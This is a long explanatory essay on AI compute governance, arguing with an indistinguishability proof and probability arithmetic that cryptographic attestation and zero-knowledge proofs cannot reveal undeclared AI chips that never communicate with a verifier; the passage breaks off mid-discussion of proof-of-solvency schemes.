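# Why cryptographic attestation cannot certify the absence of non-participating AI hardware

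## What does attestation prove, and which chips does it leave out?

Remote attestation lets a computing device give a distant party signed evidence of its identity, firmware and configuration. Cloud customers use it to check that a rented machine is genuine before they send private data to it. Researchers in AI governance also hope to use it to check whether a company or a state is keeping an agreement on AI. The largest AI models need thousands of specialised processors called AI accelerators, many of which are graphics processing units (GPUs). In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) base their whole approach on accounting for these chips. They argue that electricity has too many other uses to be the basis for verification, and that algorithms and data take up too little physical space.

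The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from computer security. The prover owns or runs the chips and wants to show that it complies. The verifier does not trust the prover and checks its claims. Either can be a government, and the prover can also be a private company.

Suppose a prover declares a site with 1,000 accelerators but owns 64 more that it has never mentioned and that never exchange a message with the verifier. If all 1,000 declared chips pass attestation, the verifier still cannot tell from the results whether the prover owns any others.

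### How one chip attests

*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, describes the general scheme. A device has a built-in key pair and a certificate in which the vendor vouches for that key. The device signs statements about itself, and a verifier checks them against a policy. Attestation on an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, the best documented case, works roughly as follows.

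The process begins at manufacture, when the vendor fuses a secret key, unique to the chip, into the silicon. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that this key certifies the attestation keys that sign the chip's reports, and that a chain of certificates links those keys to the vendor's root certificate. Without that chain, a valid signature would show only that some key had signed the report. NVIDIA's documentation for a different product, its network switch trays, describes such a chain, with a root authority at the top, an intermediate authority below it, and authorities at the manufacturing facilities at the bottom, which certify individual devices.

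According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU loads only NVIDIA-signed firmware when it powers on, and hardware then blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset. Security hardware of this type also measures what it loads. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes. In the usual design, each boot stage updates a register *r* by the rule *r* ← H(*r* ‖ *h*), where *h* is the hash of the new stage, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". The final value therefore depends on every stage and their order, and later software cannot secretly restore an earlier value.

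The verifier then sends a nonce, a random number used only once, as a challenge. Software on the host machine passes the nonce to the GPU, which returns a signed report containing the nonce and the measurements. A report saved from an earlier challenge would have the wrong nonce.

The verifier then checks the report, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a complete check covers:

- The nonce matches the one that the verifier sent, and the signature is valid.
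- The certificate chain leads to NVIDIA, and no certificate in it has expired or been revoked.
- The measurements match the reference values for that version of the driver and of the GPU's start-up firmware.

The result also includes the hardware model, a device identifier, and whether secure boot and debugging are enabled. NVIDIA publishes the reference values for each release through a query service described in the IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*.

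"Genuine" here means that NVIDIA vouches for the chip. This can be true even when another company provides the attestation service. Intel's service, for example, checks an NVIDIA GPU by forwarding the evidence to NVIDIA's own verifier and returning the answer. The design is also hard for outsiders to examine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs the attestation flow of one GPU generation from scattered sources because public specifications were lacking.

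### What current data-centre GPUs can attest

NVIDIA introduced attestation on its data-centre GPUs as part of confidential computing, a mode that isolates and encrypts a workload so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The mode arrived with the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now lists Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin as supported platforms. *Supported Platforms* names the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 for one way of deploying it. The architecture check in *GPU Claims*, however, still mentions only Hopper and the generation before it, Ampere.

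Rubin extends the unit of protection from a GPU or a server to a whole rack. This makes it necessary to bind separate components into one trusted subsystem, so that nobody can relay a report from a device elsewhere or substitute one part for another. Nertney and Gilson (2026) list this among the industry's open problems in the abstract of a June 2026 conference talk. Individually valid reports are therefore not enough to prove that certain GPUs sit together in a certain rack.

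NVIDIA's current software kit can also collect attestation evidence from supported GPUs when confidential computing mode is off. In that mode, a GPU accepts work only after an operator marks it "ready", which the operator is meant to do based on the attestation result. Outside the mode this step does not apply, which suggests that the GPU will run workloads even if nobody has ever requested an attestation report.

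These details all describe NVIDIA's version of confidential computing. Baker and colleagues note that Huawei, Graphcore and Google have also built or announced versions. Those may not work the same way.

How much a verifier should trust attestation from a hostile state is a separate question. Nertney and Mandakolathur put sophisticated physical attacks outside the scope of NVIDIA's protections, and the prover has the chips in its own building. Baker and colleagues think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. They may be right, and better engineering may one day fix these weaknesses. But attestation would still miss the 64 extra chips even if every security feature worked exactly as designed.

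### A lower bound without an upper bound

Let *N* be the number of working accelerators that the prover holds. The verifier sends out its challenges and gets back 1,000 valid reports with 1,000 different device identifiers. (The identifiers have to differ, or one chip could answer twice.) Each report required a genuine chip to sign it. If those chips belong to the prover, it follows that

*N* ≥ 1,000.

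This lower bound shows that the prover has at least 1,000 genuine chips. An agreement that limits computing power needs an upper bound, *N* ≤ 1,000, meaning that the prover has no more chips than it declared. The reports do nothing to establish that. In the example, *N* is 1,064. If the prover had never bought the extra 64 chips, *N* would be 1,000, and the declared chips would have returned the same reports, accurate in every field. The verifier therefore cannot tell from the reports whether the extra chips exist, and no cleverer exchange of messages would help.

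Nearly every claim on NVIDIA's list concerns the GPU that produced the attestation report, or the certificates and reference values used to check it. The claim that extends furthest beyond that GPU is an optional list of its physical links to NVSwitches, the chips that connect GPUs to one another. Sixty-four GPUs in a separate server, with their own switches or none, would not appear on that list. No claim covers location either, so the lower bound shows only that 1,000 chips exist and can answer through the prover, not which building they are in.

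Even the lower bound fails if device keys can be copied because, as Gloria Z points out, anyone who holds a key can in principle produce valid reports without having the chip.

One might object that silence is itself a signal. For a chip that the verifier expects to hear from, it is: if one of the 1,000 declared accelerators stops answering, the verifier notices at once. But the verifier never had the other 64 on its list. It could only miss them if it held a register of every accelerator that the prover might own, and such a register would have to come from control of manufacture and sales. Attestation can check the entries in a register but cannot show that the register is complete. (An entry that fails to answer is ambiguous too, as the chip may be broken or scrapped rather than hidden.)

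Vendors built attestation to address a cloud customer's worry that the operator will deliver less than it promised, for example by running the job on a counterfeit or outdated machine. Trusted Computing Group says that checking the serial number reassures the customer that the promised machine is doing the work. A lower bound works against a seller who overstates what it has. It doesn't help against a prover under a chip limit, who has a reason to understate, because nobody doubted that the prover had the 1,000 chips it admitted to.

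Gloria Z calls the missing property completeness and defines it as an upper bound on the computing resources that the declarations leave out. These resources include both untracked chips and known GPUs that conceal part of their work. She considers requiring every chip in a data centre to attest to approved code, which would "perhaps" give completeness within that facility. But the verifier sees only the chips that comply, so it cannot confirm that every chip does. She ultimately counts completeness among the problems with no settled design, even for a data centre whose location is known.

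Even with the inefficiencies of real training runs, 64 chips could reach 10^24 operations soon enough to matter to a regime with a threshold of that sort. A treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, uses that number as its "strict threshold". Gloria Z offers a rough calculation for a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second. If 1% of that capacity were put to undeclared use, it would reach the threshold in about 100 days. At the same assumed speed, 64 chips would need 10^24 / (64 × 10^15) seconds, or about six months, though inefficiencies would make the true figure longer.

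### Three ways for a chip to be silent

A silent chip is any working accelerator that takes no part in the protocol. Chips are silent for different reasons and leave different traces elsewhere.

The 64 could be H100s identical to the declared ones, with valid keys and certificates, that the prover keeps away from the verifier. This takes no technical skill, because a GPU produces a report when software on its host requests one, and the owner decides what software to install and what network to connect. NVIDIA describes its own fleet-monitoring software as an "opt-in, customer-installed service", and its Fleet Intelligence product, which includes attestation, works through an agent that runs on the host. If the owner leaves the agent off a machine, that machine does not report. The prover cannot easily erase the vendor's records of certifying the keys and selling the chips.

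The 64 could also be chips with no usable attestation feature, most obviously older ones. According to a reply in an NVIDIA developer-forum thread from around late 2024, *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, support on the Ampere generation was a proof of concept, and for practical purposes only Hopper had it. Support on newer chips is also uneven. According to another thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, the GB10, a small chip in the Blackwell family, lacks confidential computing, though it might still be capable of some form of attestation. Upgrading the protocol does not help with hardware already sold without the necessary keys. Tracing these chips requires sales records or a physical search.

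The remaining possibility is that the chips come from a supplier outside the scheme. A verifier that accepts only certificates leading to NVIDIA's root cannot enrol a Huawei accelerator, however good Huawei's own attestation may be. Adding Huawei's root would let honest owners enrol their Huawei chips, but would still leave out a manufacturer that had never joined, or one that worked secretly for the prover. In that last case, there may be no certificate, serial number or invoice for the verifier to request.

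The 64 chips may be in the declared building, one row away from the 1,000, or in a warehouse in another province. The verifier cannot tell these cases apart over the network, because it receives nothing from the chips in either one. Their location matters for any physical method, because an inspector can search a known building, but the search for an unknown building has to start with the whole territory.

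### Undeclared use and undeclared clusters

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two goals. The first is to show that the declared uses of large-scale AI computing follow the rules, and the second is to show that there are no undeclared uses. The second goal has two parts. Subgoal 2.A is to verify that nobody makes undeclared use of declared clusters. Subgoal 2.B is to verify that there are no undeclared clusters, either inside known data centres (2.B.1) or as standalone installations (2.B.2). A cluster here is the computing equipment and a data centre is the facility that houses it, so a declared data centre can contain an undeclared cluster.

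Suppose one of the 1,000 enrolled chips is used at night for a secret training run. Attestation can in principle help with this 2.A problem, because the chip is in the scheme and the verifier can require it to run software that logs all its work. Baker and colleagues describe certificates of this kind, signed by the chip, and say they could potentially complete 2.A and both parts of the first goal but leave a gap at 2.B. The 64 silent chips fall into that gap, under 2.B.1 if they are in the declared building and under 2.B.2 if they are in the warehouse.

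Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips over several months, partly because checks on smaller quantities would intrude on ordinary computing and would need more precise methods. Sixty-four chips on their own are below this threshold. Baker and colleagues do allow for small violations that add up across subgoals, and suggest lower thresholds for each subgoal as a buffer. But the 1,000 reports would be the same even if the example had 64,000 chips in place of the 64.

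Proposals to extend attestation to a whole site tend to add physical measures. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposes attestation for every part of a data centre, combined with access controls and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can check. That addresses 2.B.1. Baker and colleagues consider a more ambitious remedy, chips with a built-in lock that blocks forbidden workloads, so that a hidden cluster of them would be useless for violations. But this works only for chips built with the lock. Someone must first find the fabrication plants, and perhaps the older clusters too, which Baker and colleagues expect to be done largely through non-technical methods and satellite images.

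Baker and colleagues treat the whole regime as only as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a prover who means to cheat needs to get past only one and will choose the one where detection is least likely. If attestation worked flawlessly for every other subgoal but nothing covered subgoal 2.B, the easiest way to cheat would be to buy a second set of chips and leave them off the list.

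## Why can no exchange of messages reveal a chip that stays silent?

No message-based protocol can reveal a chip that stays silent and leaves the other chips undisturbed. This holds even if the verifier sends more challenges, sets harder tasks or queries the declared chips about their neighbours. A short proof covers every such protocol, including any that nobody has invented yet.

The method comes from distributed computing, which studies systems whose parts get information about one another only through messages or shared memory. Aspnes's *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) calls it an "indistinguishability argument" and presents it as the main tool for impossibility proofs. The argument constructs two situations that look the same to some participant. That participant must behave the same way in both, whatever program it runs, so if the situations require different behaviour,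 it gets at least one of them wrong.

Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, counted over 100 impossibility results and found that all of them rest on the limited information available locally to each participant. An early one, by Cremers and Hibbard, concerns two programs that share a resource only one may use at a time. They coordinate through a single memory cell, and each must eventually get its turn. Cremers and Hibbard showed that a cell with only two possible values is not enough. In one case that Lynch describes, the first program should go ahead if the second is idle and must wait if the second is using the resource, but the two situations look identical to the first program.

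A verifier looking for silent chips has the same problem. The argument for AI chips is a simple derivation by this method, not a published theorem, so its premises need to be stated in full.

### Two sites with the same transcript

In world A, the prover has the 1,000 declared accelerators and no others. In world B, it has the same 1,000, with the same software and network connections, plus the 64 silent chips. The verifier wants to accept the site in world A and reject it in world B. It bases its decision on the transcript, which includes response times, and perhaps on random numbers of its own.

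The proof needs three premises:

- The silent chips send nothing to the verifier, either directly or through anyone else.
- The silent chips do not affect the enrolled devices or anything else that answers the verifier.
- Nothing the verifier knew beforehand rules out world B.

The prover in world B must also answer as an honest prover would, and it always can. It runs the honest software on the declared chips, and if the verifier asks whether there are any other chips, it says no.

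The verifier's first message depends only on its instructions and its random numbers, so the message has the same probability distribution in both worlds. The reply comes from the same chips, running the same software under the same conditions, so the reply and its delay also have the same distribution in both. The verifier then chooses its second message in light of the first reply, and the same reasoning applies again. Continuing in this way, the whole transcript has the same distribution in both worlds, however long the exchange lasts. Since the verifier's decision depends only on the transcript and its own random numbers, it follows that

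Pr(accept | world A) = Pr(accept | world B).

If a protocol accepts honest sites 99% of the time, it also accepts the site with 64 hidden chips 99% of the time. A protocol strict enough to reject the cheating site 99% of the time would also reject 99% of honest sites.

The result can also be stated using total variation distance (TV), the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) gives a standard bound that any test between two hypotheses has a worst-case error probability of at least ½(1 − TV). If the transcripts have the same distribution under both hypotheses, TV is 0 and the bound is ½, so the verifier can do no better than ignoring the transcript and tossing a coin.

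### Why a stronger protocol does not help

Random challenges stop a prover from preparing its answers in advance, but in world B it doesn't need to, because the declared chips answer honestly as the challenges arrive. Randomness does complicate the theory slightly. *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (Goren, Moses and Spiegelman, 2020) points out that a single run of a randomised algorithm carries no information about probabilities, so one has to compare sets of runs. The proof for chips does this by comparing the distributions of transcripts, so it covers random choices by the verifier and by the chips.

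Adding more rounds doesn't help the verifier, because a cheating site and an honest one are equally likely to fail each round. Repetition strengthens a test only when the cheating site is more likely to fail. For example, if each round had an independent 10% chance of exposing a cheat, 22 rounds would expose it about 90% of the time. The proof also covers verifiers that adapt each question to the previous answers.

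Stronger cryptography gives the verifier more confidence in the messages it receives, but a silent chip sends none. A signature ties a message to the holder of a key, so even unbreakable signatures and perfectly protected keys would only make the lower bound more secure. More ambitious hardware has the same limitation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design in which a "guarantee processor", sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with an AI chip, monitors all the chip's instructions and data transfers. However much the verifier could learn about that chip, it would learn nothing about a chip that the prover had never put in an enclosure.

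Unlimited computing power would not help either. It defeats most cryptography because an encrypted message usually contains information about the original text, and its security depends on how hard that information is to extract. The transcript contains no information about the silent chips. A verifier that could break every cipher might learn all the declared chips' keys and secrets, but everything it learned would be just as likely in world A.

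A harder task would not reveal the extra chips either. If 1,000 chips can complete it, the declared chips will complete it at both the honest site and the cheating site. If it needs more than 1,000, the honest site will fail, and the cheating site can fail in the same way by leaving its extra chips idle.

If the verifier instead broadcast a demand that every accelerator within reach answer, a silent chip could ignore it unnoticed, because the verifier would not be expecting a reply from that chip. In *On the impossibility of detecting concurrency*, Goubault, Ledent and Mimram identify a related principle for programs that communicate through shared objects, which is that one cannot force two processes running in parallel to see each other. Their theorem does not directly apply to a data centre, but the difficulty is similar, because a protocol can specify only how its participants behave.

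A careless cheater can still be caught. It might send a log file that lists the extra chips, or refuse a request that an honest site would have granted. The proof concerns what a protocol can guarantee against a competent prover, and anyone designing a verification regime for states has to assume the prover is competent.

### How far a clean result should reduce suspicion

Suppose that, before any checks, the verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that the prover has the 64 extra chips. The site then passes attestation perfectly. Let *q* be the probability of a perfect pass, which is the same in both worlds. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the extra chips exist is now

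0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9*q*) = 0.1,

or 10%, exactly as before.

Now suppose that inspectors search the site instead. They would have found the chips 80% of the time if the chips existed, and they never report chips that are not there. They find nothing. A clean result had a 20% chance in world B and was certain in world A, so the probability becomes

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.022.

The suspicion has fallen from 10% to about 2.2%. The inspection is far from perfect, but its result is evidence because it depends on whether the chips are there.

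The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the site has a silent chip, divided by its probability if the site has none. *Minimum Probability of Error of List M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2021) sets out the standard result that the best test compares this ratio with the ratio of the prior probabilities. For attestation the likelihood ratio is always 1, so the decision depends only on the priors. A verifier that starts with a 10% probability that each site has a silent chip, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, should accept every such site without reading the transcript, and it will be wrong about one in ten.

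Even a physical inspection provides evidence only about the places it covers. Suppose that any extra chips are equally likely to be in the declared building or in a distant warehouse, and that inspectors search only the building. Their chance of finding the chips, if they exist, drops from 80% to 40%, and a clean result lowers the probability that extra chips exist only from 10% to about 6.3%. If the chips could only be in the warehouse, searching the building would leave that probability at 10%, just as attestation does.

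Most proposals for verifying AI agreements combine several methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) accepts that no single method is foolproof and suggests a "Swiss cheese" model, in which the strengths of one method cover the weaknesses of another. This is sensible, and the arithmetic supports it. A second clean inspection, independent of the first and equally good, would bring the suspicion down to about 0.4%. But a further round of attestation multiplies the odds by 1, so for silent chips it adds nothing to the stack. (It may still be useful to the inspectors. If they find a working accelerator that is not among the 1,000 that answered, they know at once that something is wrong.)

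The verifier may not need proof of absence, since the threat of being caught might be enough to deter cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* takes this approach, using Aumann and Lindell's model of a "covert adversary" that is willing to cheat but wants to avoid detection. A high enough chance of detection, combined with a large enough penalty, deters such an adversary. An inspection that would find the chips 80% of the time may well be enough. Attestation cannot provide this deterrent, because the site with hidden chips faces the same 1% risk of rejection as an honest site.

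### What breaks the premises

The premise most likely to fail is that the silent chips have no effect on the declared ones. If all 1,064 chips are in one building, they may share power lines, cooling and network switches. When the extra chips run a heavy job, their heat might slow the declared chips, or their traffic on a shared switch might delay the declared chips' replies. Response times are part of the transcript, so the transcript would then differ between the two worlds.

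An enrolled chip's counters record its own activity, so they could reveal an undeclared neighbour only indirectly, through some change in how the enrolled chip runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists H100 counters for power consumption, memory accesses, NVLink and PCIe traffic, and operations performed. If 1,000 enrolled devices were spread through a building with 64 undeclared ones among them, these counters would provide only indirect evidence of the 64.

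In a badly arranged site, enrolled devices could detect a silent chip through its effect on the power, cooling or network they share. But they would then be acting as sensors, and the evidence would come from that physical connection. The signature would show only that a reading came from a particular chip, and whether the reading can be relied on is a separate question. The prover also controls the physical connection. It can give the extra chips their own power supply, cooling and network, or put them in another building, so that they no longer affect the enrolled devices. If a disturbance still appears, it may have an innocent explanation, such as hot weather or ordinary servers in the next room.

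Imperfect isolation may be good enough for the prover. Suppose that the disturbance from the silent chip creates a total variation distance of at most 1 in 10,000 each time the verifier sends its challenges. The total distance over many rounds is at most the sum of these distances. With daily challenges for a year, that sum is at most 0.0365, so a protocol that accepts honest sites 99% of the time would still accept the cheating site at least 95% of the time. With hourly challenges, the sum rises to 0.876, and the guaranteed acceptance rate falls to about 11%. The verifier may catch far fewer cheating sites than this bound allows, but the bound no longer guarantees that a cheating site will usually pass. Extra rounds can therefore help the verifier, but only if there is a real leak, however small.

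Even then, the verifier would not be certain. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) states that any test between two distributions has some chance of error unless they have essentially no overlap. To be certain, the verifier would need to see a disturbance that an honest site could never produce.

Lynch describes a similar difficulty in one of the proofs in her survey, which needed one process to wait without the others knowing it was there. But the rules required every process to take a step now and then, and doing so might reveal its presence. A working accelerator similarly has to draw power and give off heat. But nothing requires that heat to reach a device that reports to the verifier, and a chip in storage gives off none.

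The premises can also fail if the prover uses results from the silent chips on the declared ones. Suppose it trains a model on the 64 silent chips and then runs it on the declared chips, where the verifier requires a record of how each model was made. The prover must leave the record blank or invent one. Baker and colleagues propose re-running parts of the declared work on physically secured chips to check whether it produces the claimed result, and an invented training history might fail that test. The prover can avoid the problem by running the model only on the silent chips.

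Alternatively, the 64 chips could secretly help with declared jobs, so that the site does more work than 1,000 chips should be able to do. They would add only 6.4% to its capacity, which the verifier could easily mistake for the result of good engineering. To tell the difference, the verifier would need to know quite precisely how efficiently the declared chips can run each job, and Baker and colleagues list estimating this as an open research problem.

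Finally, the verifier may already know that its list of chips is complete, most plausibly from records of chip production and sales. World B is then impossible from the start, but the upper bound comes from those records, not from the messages.

### The burden of proof for negative claims

The difficulty is much older than AI chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) describes it as an "asymmetric burden of proof". A state can easily show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, just as the established way to prove that one has nuclear weapons is to detonate one. Showing that it lacks the capability is much harder. A state might give a convincing account of what a known research team does, but it would struggle to show that no other team is doing forbidden work. It could publish its laws and point to cases of enforcement while secretly breaking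 those laws itself.

Harack and colleagues consider this burden heavy but not impossible to meet. They think a verifier may need a large amount of evidence of various kinds to reach high confidence in a negative claim. They also point to proof by exhaustion, which establishes a claim by checking every possible case. For the 64 chips, this would mean searching every place they could be. That is feasible for a sealed room but close to hopeless for a country, since 64 accelerators fit in a few racks.

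In practice, they write, verifiers cope in three ways. Verifiers base the process on declarations, which are limited in number and each make a concrete claim that inspectors can check. They look separately for omissions and inconsistencies, which can also discourage cheating. They also rely on a key input, such as computing power, being finite. If the verifier knew that only 1,064 chips could have reached the prover, 1,000 valid reports would leave at most 64 unaccounted for, and each further chip that answered would reduce that number.

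Harack and colleagues note, however, that secret production would make an accounting of known chips misleading. They still take some comfort in finite resources, since money and skilled workers a country devotes to known chip production are not available for secret production. A verifier might then be able to estimate roughly how large a secret programme could be. This would be more useful against a secret factory than against 64 chips.

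Nuclear inspectors have long handled declared and undeclared activity separately. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how they check declared material through measurements, surveillance and regular accounting. To look for secret facilities, they rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and on analysis of their own limited information. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds satellite images and environmental sampling, which can pick up traces of undeclared nuclear activity. It credits the International Atomic Energy Agency's combination of methods with uncovering undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran in the early 2000s and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s. These cases show that inspectors can find hidden activity, which is easier than showing that there is none. Chips may also be harder to find than nuclear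 material because they leave no chemical trace to sample.

People can provide evidence about chips that stay silent. If a technician tells the verifier about the 64 chips, the proof no longer applies, because information about them has reached the verifier through someone else. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three of their six layers of verification, but describe the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Whistleblowing's effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and 64 chips would need few people to run them. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful where the stakes are high, since the prover can employ only people it trusts or keep witnesses away from the verifier.

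Harack and colleagues are still fairly optimistic about verification as a whole. They conclude that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly because the most powerful AI needs a great deal of visible infrastructure and a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. Both are reasons to expect that a large hidden programme would be difficult, but neither involves messages from chips. They also deliberately assume that developers can train large models across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, small sites matter too, and hidden hardware is harder to find.

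Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, calls verification possible but not trivial, and suggests that a state could use cryptographic techniques to show, without revealing its secrets, that it is not building a superintelligence. In one version, the state's hardware produces a cryptographic commitment for each computation, a kind of fingerprint that identifies the data without revealing it. Later, in a secure data centre that both sides oversee, the state supplies the data, and the other side checks that it matches the commitments and that the computations followed the rules. This could work well for the hardware that makes the commitments, but the state's claim covers all its hardware, and a computation on the 64 silent chips would produce no commitment to check. The scheme therefore needs separate evidence that the state has no other hardware capable of building a superintelligence. *Mechanisms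 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise treats locating AI computing hardware as a policy goal in its own right.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* takes the most confident view, concluding that several detection methods together make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. This is compatible with the proof because the verifier could use much more than messages from chips. Under the treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, authorities would investigate sites with unusually high power consumption, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants, interview the people who build and maintain data centres, check supply-chain data and inspect suspicious buildings. They would aim to be monitoring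 every cluster larger than 1,000 H100-equivalents by day 10 and every cluster larger than 100 by day 100. They would have a further two years to track clusters of between 16 and 100, which would include a hidden cluster of 64 H100s.

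## Do zero-knowledge proofs or mutual attestation get around the limit?

Neither zero-knowledge proofs nor collective attestation can rule out extra chips that stay silent and leave the others undisturbed. Both consist of messages, so the general proof covers them. Zero-knowledge proofs can establish some negative statements, such as that a serial number is missing from a secret list, and collective attestation makes devices check one another. But each has a step that takes a complete list of the prover's chips as an input, so any upper bound on the number of chips comes from whoever supplies that list.

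### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else about the data behind it. The two parties first agree on a relation *R*(*x*, *w*), a rule that a computer can check. The public statement is *x*, and *w* is the witness, the secret data that makes the statement true. If the statement is "this puzzle has a solution", the witness is the solution.

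The verifier relies on a property called soundness. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022) describe it in *State of the Art Report* for a claim that a computation *f* on input *x* gives the output *y*. If the claim is false, the verifier will almost always reject the proof, and the analysis of the protocol gives an upper limit on the chance that it accepts.

Soundness holds even if the prover lies at every step, but it applies only to the relation that the parties wrote down, and a relation takes data as its input. Before a proof can cover the 1,064 chips, somebody has to record the chips as data.

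### A registry with 1,000 entries

Suppose the prover has a registry of 1,000 accelerators and wants to keep the serial numbers secret. It can commit to the registry with a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. It sends the root to the verifier. It then cannot change any entry without changing the root, and it needs only ten more hashes to show that a particular entry is in the registry.

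The prover can then show in zero knowledge that the registry has exactly 1,000 entries, that no serial number appears twice, and that a chip vendor's certificate backs each one. It can also prove that a given serial number is absent from the registry. If the entries are in numerical order, it does this by showing that the number would fall between two adjacent entries, without revealing which two.

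The verifier instead wants to know that every chip in *P*, the set of accelerators the prover owns, is also in *L*, the registry. This is easy to write as a relation and quick to check given both lists, but the proof needs a source for *P*. If the prover supplies *P* as part of the witness, it can leave out unregistered chips by entering the same 1,000 chips in *P* and *L*. The proof will be valid and soundness will be intact, because the statement covers only the two lists, which match.

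A prover can show that a number is absent from the registry, even though that claim is negative, because the registry is a finite piece of data and the root fixes every entry in it. The same method cannot show that a warehouse contains no unregistered hardware, because no root fixes what is in the warehouse.

Proofs of absence from a registry cannot rule out hidden chips, but they can confirm that the prover left out a particular chip if the verifier has learned its serial number from another source. Suppose customs officers find a shipping document with the serial number of one of the 64 hidden chips. The verifier can ask the prover to show that this chip is in the registry. The prover cannot do so, and a proof that the chip is absent would confirm the omission.

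The same holds on a larger scale. A chip vendor could commit to a list of every accelerator it had sold to the prover, and the prover could then show in zero knowledge that its registry contains them all, without the verifier seeing either list. If the vendor had sold the prover 1,064 chips, the proof would fail. The vendor's list now serves as *P*, and the upper bound is only as reliable as that list. Chips from a second vendor, or from a reseller whose purchases the vendor recorded under another name, would still be missing from both lists.

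### Proofs about training runs

A prover could also use zero-knowledge proofs to show how it made a model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews systems that do this. Some prove that each step of a training run used the data and model weights the developer had committed to, and these proofs can be combined into a single certificate for the whole run. Another proves that a finished model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs that an auditor picks, and the computation this takes doesn't depend on how long the training lasted.

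Suppose the prover declares a run on its 1,000 chips and supplies a perfect certificate that training program *T* produced model *M* from dataset *D*. Meanwhile, the 64 silent chips train a second model. The certificate remains valid because its statement about *M* is still true. The verifier could insist on a certificate for every model the prover has trained, but it can only ask about models it knows of, and it relies on the prover to list them.

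If the verifier required a certificate for every model that runs on the declared chips, an invented training history could not pass verification, but the prover could still keep the hidden model on the hidden chips.

Zero-knowledge proofs have a further gap that attestation does not, because they certify a computation without identifying the machine that ran it. Xia and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the guarantee doesn't depend on trusting a chip vendor, but it is a drawback for counting hardware. A genuine chip has to sign an attestation report, whereas a proof of training shows only that the arithmetic was done at some time, on some hardware. Non-participating chips could even have done part of the declared run.

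The objection that people in the field usually discuss is that zero-knowledge proofs take too long to generate. Xia and colleagues report that proving one pass of input through a model with 13 billion parameters takes close to 15 minutes. Proving one step of a lightweight form of fine-tuning, which adjusts a small add-on and leaves the main model fixed, takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for full training, which is only an assumption, a 30-day run would need about 82 years of proving on the same hardware. Checking a proof takes only milliseconds to seconds.

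These proofs may come to need much less computation. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's claim, from a blog post that was not peer reviewed, of proving 53 output tokens a second from a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100. If that holds up, proofs of everyday model use could soon be practical. If proofs took no time or computation at all, the prover could certify every operation on all 1,000 declared accelerators and account for every second of their time. This would go a long way towards ruling out undeclared use of declared clusters, but it would provide no evidence about chips that were never declared.

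A working draft from MIRI by Cankaya, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives zero-knowledge proofs a suitably limited role. Its design works much like the commitment scheme Harack describes. Network taps on the prover's cables record the traffic between servers, and the verifier later has a random sample of the records checked in an isolated environment. Zero-knowledge proofs could take over this check once they mature, and Cankaya calls them a "tentative plan B".

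Zero-knowledge proofs would not replace the taps that do the recording, and a server without a tap leaves no record to check. Cankaya's draft therefore makes physical security a prerequisite, with continuous monitoring of the taps' cabling, the people and devices that enter the data centre, and the perimeter around it. It also calls for extra mechanisms against hidden workloads. Guards, sensors and inspectors have to make sure that the evidence the cryptography processes is complete.

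### Omitted creditors

Cryptographers have partly solved a similar problem in finance. A cryptocurrency exchange may want to show that it could pay back all its customers' deposits. To do this, it has to prove that its assets are at least as large as its debts, preferably without publishing either.

For assets, the process works much like attestation. The exchange proves that it controls the keys to certain funds, which shows that it holds at least that much. Any undisclosed funds would only make it more solvent. Debts are harder to prove, because an insolvent exchange has a reason to understate them. It can commit to a list of customer balances and prove in zero knowledge that they add up to a given total, but the proof doesn't cover customers whom the exchange left off the list.

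The usual solution is to have the customers check. Each customer receives enough information to confirm that the committed list includes their own balance, and anyone whose balance is missing can complain. Suppose the exchange leaves out *k* customers and each of them checks with probability *c*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one notices is

1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*.

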